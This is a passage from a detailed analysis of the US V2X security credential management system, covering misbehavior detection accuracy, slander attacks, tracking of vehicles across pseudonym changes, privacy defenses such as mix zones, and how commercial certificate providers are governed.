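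NextGen's developers recorded honest traffic once and altered the messages afterward. This makes new attacks easy to add, but no driver in the data brakes or swerves because of a false message. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) addresses this with a dataset that also records how the vehicles respond. Wehmer and Baumgart (2021) argue in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection* that counting correctly classified messages cannot support valid claims about a detector's real-world effect.

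### What the scores say

Three measures matter most for revocation. Recall is the share of bad senders that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good senders that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged senders that are bad. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which equals 1 only if both P and R equal 1.

In SCA's simulations, some machine-learning detectors did slightly better than fixed rules, but they took about 800 times as long to compute. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium concluded in 2021 that well-calibrated fixed rules could suit the first deployments better, partly because nobody yet had enough data to train machine-learning detectors.

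*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) reports much stronger results for a newer learned detector. The detector uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards and penalties, and its input is a sequence of messages together with its own earlier decisions. Sedar and Kalalas compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on five kinds of misbehavior from VeReMi. They also deleted up to 20 percent of the data to imitate failed sensors and lost messages. The table gives results for complete data and for data with values missing purely at random.

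| Misbehavior | New detector: accuracy, complete data | New detector: F1, complete data | New detector: F1, 20% missing | XGBoost: F1, complete data | XGBoost: F1, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position repeated | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random positions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speeds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
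| Delayed messages | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The new detector's score for a repeated position with 20 percent missing is 0.58 in the paper's table and one passage, though an earlier sentence gives 0.88. Detection held up better when the gaps followed a pattern, and the new detector's F1 then stayed between 0.80 and 0.93 with 20 percent missing.

The paper does not give precision, recall or the false-positive rate, so we can't tell from its scores how many honest cars would be wrongly flagged. An accuracy of 0.99 means one error in 100 decisions. If 30 percent of the messages were bad, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if every error was a missed attack, to about 1.4 percent, if every error was a false alarm.

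Small error rates also add up, because a car sends up to 72,000 messages in two hours of driving. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per message, a listener that heard them all would raise 72 false alarms about one honest car in those two hours. At 1.4 percent, it would raise about 1,000. A car therefore has to combine many results before it reports another car, and accuracy on single messages is a poor measure of how many honest cars it would report.

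Sedar and Kalalas also penalized their detector more for a missed attack than for a false alarm, and configured XGBoost the same way. This makes sense for a car deciding whether to trust a warning. In revocation, however, a false alarm can deprive an innocent driver of privacy for months, so the MA should require stronger evidence than a car needs to ignore a message.

### Unfamiliar attacks, faults and real roads

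An attacker who knows how detectors work can adapt. Sedar and Kalalas tested one who knows the average and spread of normal values and inserts plausible false values where data is missing. They tested this only on random speeds, which both detectors had caught almost perfectly. With 1 percent of the data missing, the attacker fooled the new detector in 72 to 74 percent of attempts, depending on the pattern of gaps, and XGBoost in less than 5 percent. The new detector's accuracy in these tests was still about 0.9, so a detector can have high overall accuracy and still be weak against a particular attack.

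In another test, the attacker replaced some of the values with misleading ones. This time the new detector did better, so neither method is safer against every attack. The new detector's F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.93 at the strongest setting, while XGBoost fell to 0.83 and flagged many honest messages.

Learned detectors may also need retraining when a new kind of attack appears. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium says fixed rules do not, but this is true only if the new attack breaks an existing rule. According to the VeReMi website, attacks in NextGen are harder to detect than those in the Extension, so high scores on the older data probably overstate how well a detector would do against newer attacks.

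A car with a frozen satellite receiver repeats one position, and an attacker can deliberately send the same data. VeReMi's Extension distinguishes malfunctions from attacks, but a detector that checks only whether a message is false cannot. It also cannot tell whether the car is itself the victim of an attack. 5GAA describes attackers who transmit fake satellite signals, which cause an honest car to broadcast a false position. Every report about that car would be correct, but revoking its credentials would punish the wrong person. Temporary faults, such as losing the satellite signal in a tunnel, can also make a car send false data without any malice. In these cases the MA needs to know whether the errors continue elsewhere, and warning the owner would often be a better first step than revocation.

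There is much less evidence from real roads. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) used vehicle movements that the US government had recorded every tenth of a second, but simulated the sensor noise, the radio and the misbehavior. It therefore tested detection with real driving but not with real equipment. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium said in 2021 that large field tests had begun but had not produced sufficient results. *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) presents misbehavior detection that IRT SystemX, the research institute behind SCA, developed with partners including Renault Ampere. A demonstration on one vehicle can show that the software runs, but measuring rare errors takes a large trial. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one honest car in 1,000, a trial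 would need about 3,000 honest cars with no false flags.

### How one car can pose as twenty accusers

Attackers can use false reports to get an honest car revoked, which 5GAA calls a slander attack. Because a car has 20 valid certificates at once, a single attacker can sign 20 reports that appear to come from different cars.

Henry describes a possible attack in which the attacker broadcasts as if it were 20 vehicles somewhere else, then reports that the victim is claiming a false location. The reports contain real messages from the victim, with valid signatures. The attacker uses its own certificates to sign the reporters' messages, and could also use them to sign messages from "neighbors" who support the story. An MA that only checked signatures and counted certificates would find 20 witnesses against the victim.

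The MA therefore has to investigate the reporters as well as the suspect. It asks an LA whether the reporters' certificates belong to one device, and 19 comparisons are enough to show that all 20 accusers are the same device. If a rule required reports from three cars, an attacker would then need three real devices, or the keys from three, however many certificates each device had.

This protection takes some privacy away from honest reporters, because the MA learns which of their reports came from the same car. Henry warns that drivers who care about privacy might stop reporting. He suggests relying mainly on traffic lights and other roadside equipment, which have one certificate at a time and no journeys to keep private. But this equipment can observe only the roads where it is installed, and an attacker could behave well near it. Linkage also doesn't protect against false accusations that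 the MA itself inserts.

### How many flagged cars would really be bad

Even without slander, false alarms are a serious problem when misbehavior is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 250 million cars and one in 10,000 is bad. Each car is checked once, and the check flags 99 percent of bad cars and 0.1 percent of good ones. It would flag 24,750 of the 25,000 bad cars but also about 250,000 good ones, so only 9 percent of the flagged cars would be bad.

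The same check would look excellent on a typical dataset because a larger share of the cars are bad. If 30 percent were bad, as in the VeReMi Extension, 99.8 percent of the flags would be right. Accuracy is even more misleading, because a program that called every car honest would be 99.99 percent accurate on the invented fleet without ever catching a bad car.

Requiring more than one report greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. Suppose two cars check each vehicle and the MA acts only if both flag it. The chance that both wrongly flag a good car is 0.1 percent of 0.1 percent, or one in a million. The table also covers the case where one false alarm makes a second more likely.

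| Rule | Bad cars flagged | Good cars flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 24,750 | 250,000 | 9% |
| Two reports, independent errors | 24,500 | 250 | 99% |
| Three reports, independent errors | 24,260 | Fewer than 1 | More than 99.99% |
| Two reports, and a second false alarm follows the first 10% of the time | 24,500 | 25,000 | Just under 50% |
| Two reports, and a second false alarm follows the first half the time | 24,500 | 125,000 | 16% |

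Errors are likely to be correlated in practice. Cars of the same model may run the same detector, with the same flaw. Tall buildings can distort the satellite positioning of every car on a street, and cars with the same outdated map may all conclude that a car on a new road is driving through a field. Two reports made a second apart in the same place are therefore weaker evidence than two made days apart in different places by cars with different software. But to combine reports from different days, the MA has to link the suspect's certificates across several journeys, which means tracking the car more, even if it is innocent.

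A fixed number of reports also becomes easier to reach as more cars do the checking. If 1,000 cars independently checked each vehicle in a year, good cars would collect one false report each on average. About 26 percent of good cars would collect at least two, and about 900,000 would collect at least five. With a threshold of ten, which Chen and colleagues used in their simulation, fewer than 30 good cars would reach it. A car that misbehaved constantly would still pass ten easily, but one that sent a few dangerous messages and then stopped might never reach it.

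## How far cars can be tracked without any authority's help

Dividing the records protects drivers only from people who need those records to track them. Cars broadcast unencrypted messages, and anyone can buy a receiver. If the messages alone show that two certificates belong to the same car, a listener can link them without asking a linkage authority.

### Matching messages across a certificate change

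Each message gives the car's position, speed and heading, so a listener can predict where the car will be when it sends the next one a tenth of a second later. Even hard braking, at 5 meters per second squared, would shift that point by only 2.5 centimeters. If a message under a new certificate comes from the predicted spot and no other car is within a few meters, the same car almost certainly sent it.

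A listener can sometimes match an old certificate to a new one by elimination, without any prediction, because only one certificate disappears from a street and only one new one appears. A basic safety message also contains a trail of the car's past positions. Unless the car clears this trail at each certificate change, the first message under the new certificate shows the route driven under the old one. The radio's network addresses must also change at the same time as the certificate. According to *C-V2X Security Requirements and Procedures* (2018), the cellular standards body 3GPP suggests this for cars with cellular radios, but leaves privacy on the direct link between cars to regional regulators and operators.

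Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks*, simulated a listener who receives every message. They put 25 to 250 cars on one square kilometer of central Boston for 1,000 seconds. Each car sent its position and a changing identifier, normally once a second. The tracking program used a Kalman filter to predict each car's next position, then chose the most probable way to assign the new messages to existing tracks. The researchers measured the longest stretch over which the program followed each car correctly.

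| Condition | Average time tracked, out of 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|
| New identifier with every message, light traffic | About 800 |
| New identifier with every message, dense traffic | About 700 |
| Same identifier for 4 to 10 seconds | Almost 1,000 |
| Only 10 or 20 percent of cars have radios | More than 900 |

A car is easier to track when it keeps an identifier for longer, because messages that share an identifier are already linked and the listener has fewer identifier changes to link across. In the SCMS, a car keeps a certificate for about five minutes, or up to 3,000 messages. The result for sparse radios matters for early deployments, when equipped cars seldom meet.

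Nearly all the program's errors happened at intersections. It did much worse when cars sent messages two or more seconds apart, and when the researchers added random errors of 1 or 2 meters to each position. Real satellite errors would hinder it less, since they usually shift successive positions by about the same amount. Wiedersheim and colleagues note that deliberately blurring the positions would make most safety applications useless.

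### What a few receivers can do

Few eavesdroppers can cover every street. Petit, Broekhuis and colleagues (2015), in *Connected Vehicles*, tested a cheaper attack that covered only two intersections on the campus of the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They fitted a transmitter to a security guard's vehicle and placed receivers near the intersections for 16 days. The vehicle made 411 trips and sent about 2.7 million messages, and the receivers picked up 2.5 percent of them.

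The paper reports that two receivers can identify whether the vehicle is in the residential or the university part of the campus 78 percent of the time, and which road it is on 40 percent of the time. Covering eight of the 21 main intersections raises the second figure to 90 percent. The researchers largely calculated these rates from the vehicle's own log, assuming that a receiver would pick up everything within 35 meters of an intersection and filling in the roads between. The 78 percent is for the best of ten possible pairs of intersections. The average pair gave 70 percent, and guessing at random between the two zones would be right half the time.

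The calculation also assumes that the listener recognizes the vehicle each time it passes a receiver. The experiment did not test whether tracking works despite frequent certificate changes, although *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) cites the 40 and 90 percent as evidence that it does. Petit and colleagues only modeled the effect of changes, assuming that three other cars always changed certificates at the same moment and that nobody could tell the four apart. In that model, when the car changed certificates every five minutes, the listener had to cover 12 intersections to get the same result as with eight and no changes.

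That raises the price of tracking by half, but the price was low to begin with. At €500 a receiver, covering eight intersections would cost €4,000. Petit and colleagues estimated that covering all of Enschede at the same density would cost €327,000, or about €33,000 with €50 hobbyist computers.

The best test of linking with partial coverage is a simulation of the change rule recommended for Europe, by Escher, Sontowski and colleagues (2021), in *How well can your car be tracked*. Under this rule, a car changes its certificate:

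- when it starts a journey
- at a random point 800 to 1,500 meters later
- after at least another 800 meters and then 2 to 6 more minutes of driving
- after a further 10 to 20 kilometers, and every 25 to 35 kilometers from then on

The simulation covered a day's traffic in Luxembourg City, with 214,315 cars over 156 square kilometers. About 16 cars per square kilometer were on the road at any one time, fewer than in the Boston simulation. The listener heard everything within 100 meters of 50, 100 or 200 junctions. It learned typical travel times between junctions from cars that had not changed certificates on the way, then used those times to match cars leaving one observed area with cars later entering another under a new certificate.

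| Junctions covered | Cars heard at least once | Links that were correct, using position and time | Links that were correct, also using length and width | Cars followed throughout, among those with a hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 100 | 91% | 8% | 59% | 68% |
| 200 | 96% | 12% | 71% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and covers each car from the first time the listener heard it to the last. Escher and colleagues report that the listener followed more than 80 percent of cars throughout. Their figure includes cars that never changed certificates while out of the listener's range, which make up 41 percent of the cars at 200 junctions and 64 percent at 50. Excluding those cars gives a fairer measure of what changing certificates achieves, and about seven in ten of the remaining cars were still traceable.

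The attack mostly failed when it used only position and time. Real cities offer many routes between two junctions, and traffic lights and jams make travel times irregular. Earlier studies used simpler maps. The 2017 survey cites work by Buttyán and colleagues in which a listener at half of all intersections had a 90 percent success rate, but Escher and colleagues point out that that study's map of Budapest included only a few major roads.

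There is less evidence on the US rule. Escher and colleagues mention a successful attack by Troncoso and colleagues in 2011 on an earlier US scheme, IntelliDrive, but call its traffic scenario rather unrealistic. The Luxembourg results may be a rough guide, because a car changing credentials every five minutes would make about three changes during the average simulated trip of 16 minutes, close to the 2.8 under the European rule.

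Reusing certificates weakens the US scheme in one respect. A listener needs 19 correct links to connect all 20 of a car's certificates, and can then recognize the car wherever it appears until the week ends. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* suggests using each certificate only once, which would require about eight times as many certificates for a car driven two hours a day.

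*CAMASA* (2026) provides newer evidence from real traffic. It is a dataset of messages that roadside units collected from production vehicles, mainly Volkswagens with factory-installed radios. Its developers describe linking messages from the same vehicle across certificate changes to reconstruct continuous routes past several roadside units. This shows that the technique works on ordinary cars, but not how often it mistakenly joins two different cars. Such data could also train better trackers. The Luxembourg listener learned only traffic counts and travel times, and Escher and colleagues expected improved learning algorithms to link more certificates.

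### Vehicle size and the radio signal

Length and width were decisive for tracking cars in Luxembourg because they never change. Escher and colleagues compared the sizes of 322,359 registered cars, rounded to the nearest 10 centimeters. Only 99 cars had a size that no other car shared, but about 6 percent shared theirs with fewer than 100 others. Such a car will rarely be at the same junction as another car of its size. Each car of the most common size shared it with 8,702 others.

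The 0.2-meter tolerance that NHTSA proposed would make cars harder to track only if manufacturers rounded sizes to it. A car that always reports the same slightly wrong length is just as easy to recognize. Coarser rounding would put more cars in each group, but it would make collision warnings somewhat less accurate, because they depend on where a car ends.

Small manufacturing differences between transmitters leave traces in the radio signal, which a receiver can use as a fingerprint even when a message's contents reveal nothing. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Frequency Fingerprints Extraction for LTE-V2X*, developed a fingerprinting method for cellular car radios that estimates and removes the distortion the signal picks up on its way. They report that it works well regardless of the vehicle's speed. Their aim was to catch impostors, but the same method could recognize an honest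 car after it changes certificates. A tracker would only have to tell a few cars apart, because timing and location rule out the rest. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* had already called for research on this problem in 2009.

A car may also have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which use their own identifiers. If these change at different times from the V2X certificate, an eavesdropper can use whichever identifier has stayed the same to link the old and new values of the one that changed. *CrossLink* (2026) examines this kind of attack on consumer devices, using captured radio traffic and simulated movements through Monaco. It did not involve V2X radios, but the same reasoning applies to any car that transmits on several systems.

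### Silence, mix zones and decoys

The simplest defense is for a car to stop transmitting while it changes certificates, so that the listener loses track of it, but other cars then lose track of it too. Petit and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lefèvre and colleagues, which found that silences longer than two seconds seriously impair systems that prevent collisions at intersections. An adaptive version allowed only about 10 percent of certificate changes when the silence was longer than two seconds. In the Boston simulation, tracking also began to fail at an interval of roughly two seconds. A silence long enough to confuse a good tracker is therefore likely to endanger someone at an intersection, which is where cars mix most and where certificate changes would otherwise work best.

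Some proposals limit the danger by having cars go silent only at low speed or at a gas station. *Software-Defined Location Privacy Protection for Vehicular Networks* (2020) notes that other proposals ignore the effect on safety messages, and that the strategies are hard to compare because researchers score each one with its own measure of privacy.

Cars can keep transmitting if they change certificates together in a mix zone, an area where outsiders cannot follow them. In the version tested in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020), a roadside unit gives approaching cars a shared key. The cars use it to encrypt their messages inside the zone, so they can still read one another's messages but an outside listener cannot.

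The researchers simulated 138,259 vehicles in Luxembourg over 24 hours, with mix zones at 25 of the busiest intersections and a listener beside each. The listener compared vehicle lengths, the time each car took to cross, and the roads and directions that were physically possible. It linked about 73 percent of pseudonym changes in quiet periods and 62 percent at rush hour. In these averages, a correct match among two equally likely candidates counts as half. A mix zone alone evidently hides few cars, because often only one of the cars leaving could be the one that entered.

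Khodaei and Papadimitratos therefore add decoys. Some cars leaving the zone also broadcast messages that appear to come from a nonexistent car, so the listener sees more candidates than there are vehicles. When half the cars did this, the average linking rate fell from about 68 percent to about 18 percent. Each participating car had to send about 1.5 extra kilobytes per second, and each roadside unit had to send about 45. The extra computation took only a few milliseconds per second in the car.

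Ghost cars would be dangerous if real drivers reacted to them, so the roadside unit gives each participating car a list of the ghosts' certificates, which tells it which cars to ignore. The list is compact, at about 15 kilobytes for 1,000 certificates. The simulation assumes that participants are honest, but an attacker who owned an approved car could obtain the list and undo much of the protection. Radio fingerprinting might also identify ghosts without the list, since a ghost's messages come from the same transmitter as a real car's. Khodaei and Papadimitratos acknowledge this weakness and leave it for future work.

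A more drastic alternative is to encrypt every message everywhere. *ALI* (Rezazadeh Baee, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme that adds 149 bytes to each message and can check about 700 messages in a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor. A listener without an approved unit could not read the messages. However, cars would have to contact a central authority every day, and that authority could trace any of them by itself, which the SCMS was built to prevent insiders from doing.

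### Which attackers the split stops

Brecht and colleagues write that their goal for the SCMS is for V2V communication not to increase the risk that someone is tracked. The system's designers never claimed that it would defeat an eavesdropper who can receive every message. Brecht and colleagues place radio fingerprinting and large networks of receivers outside the scope of their work, and say that countering them would take further technical measures and possibly legislation. They also say that the best rule for changing certificates is still being researched.

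It is doubtful that the system meets even this limited goal. People can already follow a car or photograph its license plate, but a cheap receiver can log every equipped car within range, day or night, without the clear view a camera needs, and a computer can search the log immediately. Escher and colleagues conclude that V2X will reduce location privacy even with the European change rule.

The tracks a listener collects have no names attached, but they often begin and end at somebody's home. Petit and colleagues cite an analysis of a week of GPS traces from Detroit that located the homes of 85 percent of the drivers. The directory lookups they mention produced the right name only 5 percent of the time. A listener interested in one known person could skip the lookup by putting a receiver near that person's house.

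The split stops an employee of a single authority from tracking a car using that authority's records and a few scattered recordings. Certificate changes give similar protection against an outsider with receivers in only a few places, unless the car is an unusual size or reuses a certificate within the same week.

Neither measure protects much against someone who covers most of the junctions along a route, or who can recognize individual transmitters. The most likely tracker is the operator of the roadside units, such as a city's traffic department. It already has receivers at the busiest junctions and legitimate reasons to run them, so drivers' privacy there depends on how long it may keep the messages and how it may use them.

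## What pilots and commercial operation have shown

Cars and roadside units in the United States have signed messages with certificates from this family of systems since 2012, first from federal prototypes and now from commercial providers. There is good evidence that the authorities can issue certificates in everyday service, but much less that they can find a misbehaving car and revoke its certificates through its linkage seeds. The companies that now run the authorities may also be less separate than the designers intended.

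### The federal trials

The Safety Pilot Model Deployment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, put radios in nearly 3,000 cars, trucks and buses. The pilot tested the radios and driver warnings, but each certificate lasted only five minutes, so it offers little evidence about the later scheme, in which a car reuses 20 certificates for a week.

That scheme first ran in a proof of concept that the U.S. government set up in 2016, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium. An archived federal page, *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, describes it as a temporary service for a limited list of applications. Enrolling a device required an application to USDOT. USDOT expected the system to last through December 2020 and hoped that private industry would use the lessons to build a national one. The *SCMS CV Pilots Documentation* describes separate environments for testing and production.

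Three pilots were its main users. New York equipped about 3,000 vehicles, Tampa about 1,000 (mostly private cars), and Wyoming a few hundred trucks and highway vehicles. These fleets were too small for some of the privacy measures to work as planned. None of them could fill the RA's shuffling pile of 10,000 requests in a day. At 20 certificates per car per week, spread evenly, 3,000 cars produce about 8,600 requests a day, a week's supply for roughly 430 cars. A fleet of 400 produces about 1,140, a week's supply for 57 cars. If the PCA picked two certificates at random from the smaller pile, they would belong to the same car about once in 60 tries.

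The pilots also had a misbehavior authority (MA), which the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium describes as a single, centralized authority for detection and revocation. The detection software of the time ran only basic checks on safety messages, and only devices that supported it could send reports. SAE's common US format for those reports did not yet exist.

An MA may exist without ever having revoked a car because of reports from traffic. Engineers could stage a revocation by putting a test unit on the revocation list and checking that other units ignore its messages. That would show that the cryptography and the distribution of the list work, but not how often the MA accuses the wrong car, which even New York's fleet was barely large enough to measure.

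### A mandate that never came, and less spectrum

The designers planned for a fleet in which nearly every vehicle has a radio, because NHTSA intended to require one. The rule it proposed in December 2016 would have covered all new light vehicles from model year 2022, according to *National Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Deployment Support* (Kolleda, Poling and colleagues, 2018), a study for USDOT. By January 2018, when they finished the study, indications from NHTSA had already put the rule in doubt. Kolleda, Poling and colleagues argued that the country needed a national SCMS anyway, because traffic signals and other roadside equipment also had to send trustworthy messages. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023.

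Without a mandate, cars with radios seldom meet each other. If one car in ten has a radio, only one encounter in a hundred is between two equipped cars. This makes misbehavior harder to detect, because few equipped cars will be nearby to check a car that sends false positions. It also makes honest cars easier to track, as the Boston simulation showed.

The radio band for these messages also shrank. The Federal Communications Commission had reserved 75 megahertz near 5.9 gigahertz for them. In November 2020 it voted to give the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and to move vehicle messages in the remaining 30 from the older short-range radios to cellular ones, known as cellular V2X. It adopted the final rules for cellular V2X in November 2024.

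The change of radio leaves the credential system largely intact, since certificates can be used to sign messages on either kind of radio. Kolleda and colleagues had expected the SCMS to serve several kinds. But the two kinds cannot communicate with each other, so a city with older equipment has to replace it. The narrower band also leaves less room to broadcast revocation lists.

USDOT's current plans concentrate on the roadside. In August 2024 it set a target of covering the whole National Highway System with V2X by 2036. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study notes that federal guidance already requires an SCMS for an interoperable connected intersection. But roadside units' certificates contain no linkage values, so a city could equip all its intersections, meet every requirement and never use a linkage authority.

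### Who runs the system now

Kolleda and colleagues described three ways to own and govern a national system: public, private, or a public-private partnership. They also suggested that the government could start the system and later hand over its operation while keeping oversight. They worried most that nobody would choose a model, and that the SCMS might then grow haphazardly, with uneven security and enrolled devices that did not meet the standard requirements.

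The United States has ended up close to the private option. USDOT reported in an April 2024 fact sheet that several commercial providers supply certificates for real deployments. These providers come from several countries. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study listed INTEGRITY Security Services in the United States and Microsec in Hungary, among others. AUTOCRYPT, which publishes a statement of practice for its root authority (AUTOCRYPT, 2026), is based in Seoul.

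SCMS Manager LLC, founded in January 2021, sets the common rules. According to AUTOCRYPT, it represents carmakers, equipment suppliers and transportation agencies, and it checks each year that the root authorities and electors under contract with it comply with its policies. It can recommend removing those that fail from the system. Public agencies can join free as observers, but they cannot vote on the organization's work or lead its working groups, according to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study.

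Certificate providers went several years without a common policy, and in July 2025 5GAA reported that the United States and Canada still lacked a commonly accepted one. Some providers had written their own, which 5GAA called incomplete, and SCMS Manager had published an initial version. In 5GAA's example, two cars with certificates from different providers will ignore each other's messages if neither provider's root authority trusts the other's, even when both cars are correctly equipped and send accurate messages.

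In its 2026 statement, AUTOCRYPT says it follows the SCMS Manager Certificate Policy when issuing certificates. Providers therefore have at least a common policy to cite, though one company's statement doesn't show how widely the others have accepted it.

### What electors and auditors check

A certificate trust list contains the root authorities that each device should trust. In North America, a group of electors signs the list. *Security policies*, from the international standards committee for transport systems (ISO/TC 204), explains that Europe relies on a central policy authority instead.

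In 5GAA's draft policy, a new list of roots needs signatures from three of the five electors. Someone who stole two electors' keys could not add a false root, and the system could still update the list if two electors were offline. But a committee of the managing organization decides which roots to include, and the electors must sign whenever they receive a properly authenticated request, so the quorum would not stop a bad decision by the committee.

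Electors also have no part in protecting drivers' privacy. They never see linkage values and cannot tell whether a provider has pooled its records. Under the draft, that task belongs to accredited auditors, who examine each provider before it starts and at regular intervals afterward, and the provider sends the results to the managing organization.

The draft has two weaknesses for anyone who wants auditors to protect privacy. The first is that a company can end up judging its own LA. The committee uses audit results to decide whether to trust a root authority, but the authority that issued an LA's or MA's certificate assesses the risk of working with it, and one company could run both that authority and the LA. The managing organization would still receive the company's audit results, but its strongest sanction is to remove the root from the trust list. Other devices would then reject every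 car under that root, so the organization would probably hesitate to do this over a privacy failure.

The other weakness is that the draft's list of events providers must log does not specifically include the MA's questions to an LA about whether two certificates belong to the same car. The list has a dozen kinds of event, including entry to buildings, changes to staff roles, backups and decisions on certificate requests. It also covers each time one authority authenticates itself to another. A provider could follow the list and record that the MA connected to the LA 500 times in a month, without recording which certificates it asked about. An auditor would need a record of those certificates to notice that the MA was tracking someone.

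### Whether one company may run everything

5GAA's draft appears to allow one company to run the RA, the PCA, both LAs and the MA. It defines a provider as the operator of one or more components from a list that includes all of these. It also allows a participant to hold several roles unless a rule prohibits it, but adds that some combinations may be prohibited because of conflicts of interest.

One rule deals directly with pseudonyms. It requires a provider that serves vehicles to separate the PCA from the RA and the Enrollment Certificate Authority "logically and on the level of trusted roles", and it forbids those three from exchanging data that would break pseudonymity. It does not mention the LAs or the MA.

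Brecht and colleagues set a much stricter standard. The table compares the two for the combinations that threaten privacy.

| Combination | Brecht and colleagues | Pseudonym rule in 5GAA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| PCA and RA | Separate organizations | One company allowed, with separate systems and staff roles |
| PCA and either LA | Separate organizations | Not named |
| First LA and second LA | Separate organizations | Not named |
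| MA with the PCA, the RA or an LA | Separate organizations | Not named |
| Location obscurer proxy with the RA or the MA | Separate organizations | Not named |

The draft may have these gaps because 5GAA adapted it from the European certificate policy. Europe's system has no linkage authorities to separate, and in 2021 its policy had no role for a misbehavior authority. 5GAA would have needed to rewrite any rule meant for two kinds of authority to fit a system with more.

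Logical separation roughly means that the components use different accounts and databases, and separation of trusted roles means that different employees control them. The draft also requires at least two trusted people to be involved in access to the hardware that holds an authority's keys. Logs must show who performed each step in the life of a certificate, and background checks must be repeated every five years. Together these measures make it hard for one curious employee of the RA to look up the PCA's records.

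They protect much less against the company itself. Its management can reassign staff, merge databases or sell the business. An intruder who took over the company's central administration might reach all the components, especially since the draft allows the RA, PCA, LAs and MA to run in a cloud environment. The draft also bars individuals from holding more than one identity without the root authority's approval, but if one company runs everything, a colleague would be giving that approval.

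The draft is a nonbinding proposal, so SCMS Manager or a customer could demand more. But practice already leans toward combined operation. USDOT's training module from about 2020 described a deployment that used one provider for everything from the root down. AUTOCRYPT defines a provider in nearly the same words as 5GAA's draft and lists the same components. BlackBerry publishes one statement of practice for both its enrollment authority and its PCA, which shows that both belong to one organization but not how the company separates them internally.

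Stronger separation would still be possible in this market. Henry describes the design as letting carmakers, fleet owners and traffic managers take separate roles. A carmaker could run its own RA, buy certificates from one commercial provider and hire two others as LAs. Each record would then belong to a different company with its own lawyers and reputation to protect. But the carmaker would have to manage several contracts instead of one, and unless a common policy requires the extra separation, a company that pays for it gains little over competitors that do not.

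### How long the records last

The longer the authorities keep their records, the longer their separation matters. 5GAA's draft requires all components to keep archived records for at least five years after the corresponding certificate expires, and documents about certificate requests for at least seven.

The draft's list of records to archive does not mention linkage seeds. If the rule covers them, an LA would have to keep a car's initial seed for five years after the last certificate in the car's three-year stock expired. Someone who recorded the car's broadcasts in its first week could then link them eight years later with help from both LAs, or from one company that ran both.

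The seven-year rule could have a similar effect on the PCA and the RA, if the stored hashes that tie pseudonyms to enrollment certificates count as documentation of a request. An auditor needs some of these records to check that the authorities behaved properly, but five years is far longer than a revocation needs. A better policy would keep the logs of who asked what for years and delete the data that links certificates soon after the certificates expire.

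### What "deployed" can mean

Official descriptions often call the SCMS operational. The word is accurate for some parts of the system and harder to support for others.

| Part of the system | Evidence that it runs |
|---|---|
| Issuing certificates | USDOT reports several commercial providers serving real deployments |
| A shared list of trusted roots | USDOT reports that the industry has developed one, but in July 2025 5GAA still found no commonly accepted policy behind it |
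| A common format for misbehavior reports | SAE International issued the US standard on August 30, 2024 |
| A single MA for the country | The pilots had one; the current standard expects one for each application domain |
| Revocation through linkage seeds | The standards specify it; USDOT describes the revocation list but gives no number of revoked devices and no example |

Commercial providers were issuing certificates at least four months before the common US report format existed, according to the dates in the table. A car could therefore have had a valid certificate from a commercial provider, signed correct messages and checked a revocation list while having no standard way to report a nearby vehicle that was sending nonsense.

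Cars can download and check a revocation list even if it is empty. An empty list might mean that no car had misbehaved, that no car had reported misbehavior, or that no misbehavior authority was processing the reports. A receiver can't tell these cases apart, so cars downloading and checking a list is no evidence that anyone investigates misbehavior.

Outsiders can test part of this. 5GAA's draft requires each provider to publish its revocation lists, and AUTOCRYPT gives a public address for its own. An entry that contains linkage seeds differs in form from one that lists a single certificate, so anyone could count how many cars each provider revokes through linkage each month. The count would include test units and would not show why the authorities revoked a car. Outsiders could judge accuracy only if the MA also published how many reports it received, how many led to revocation, and how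 many owners later showed that their cars had not misbehaved.

### One misbehavior authority or several

With several providers, someone also has to handle reports that one provider's car makes about another provider's car. Investigating such a report involves the PCA, RA and LAs of the reported car's provider. 5GAA's draft requires all providers to cooperate with MAs. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium notes that an MA in the current standard is "central for a particular application domain", so collision warnings and road tolls, for example, could have different MAs.

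Before Canada had a system, the security company Escrypt wrote a study for the Canadian transport ministry on who should manage misbehavior. According to the consortium's summary, the study compared management led by government, shared equally between government and industry, or led by industry in a partnership. The industry-led partnership came out best on the study's criteria of security, privacy, sovereignty, interoperability, affordability and accessibility. A working group from industry and government would set the rules, a single MA would serve everyone, and private companies would pay its operating costs. Escrypt accepted that this would give Canada less sovereignty over the system.

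A single misbehavior authority (MA) solves the problem of reports that cross between providers, and it sees all the evidence about a car in one place. It also gives more power to the authority that can already learn the most through its requests. If a separate organization ran the MA, each provider would at least have a reason to check those requests, whereas a provider that ran its own MA would be checking requests from itself.

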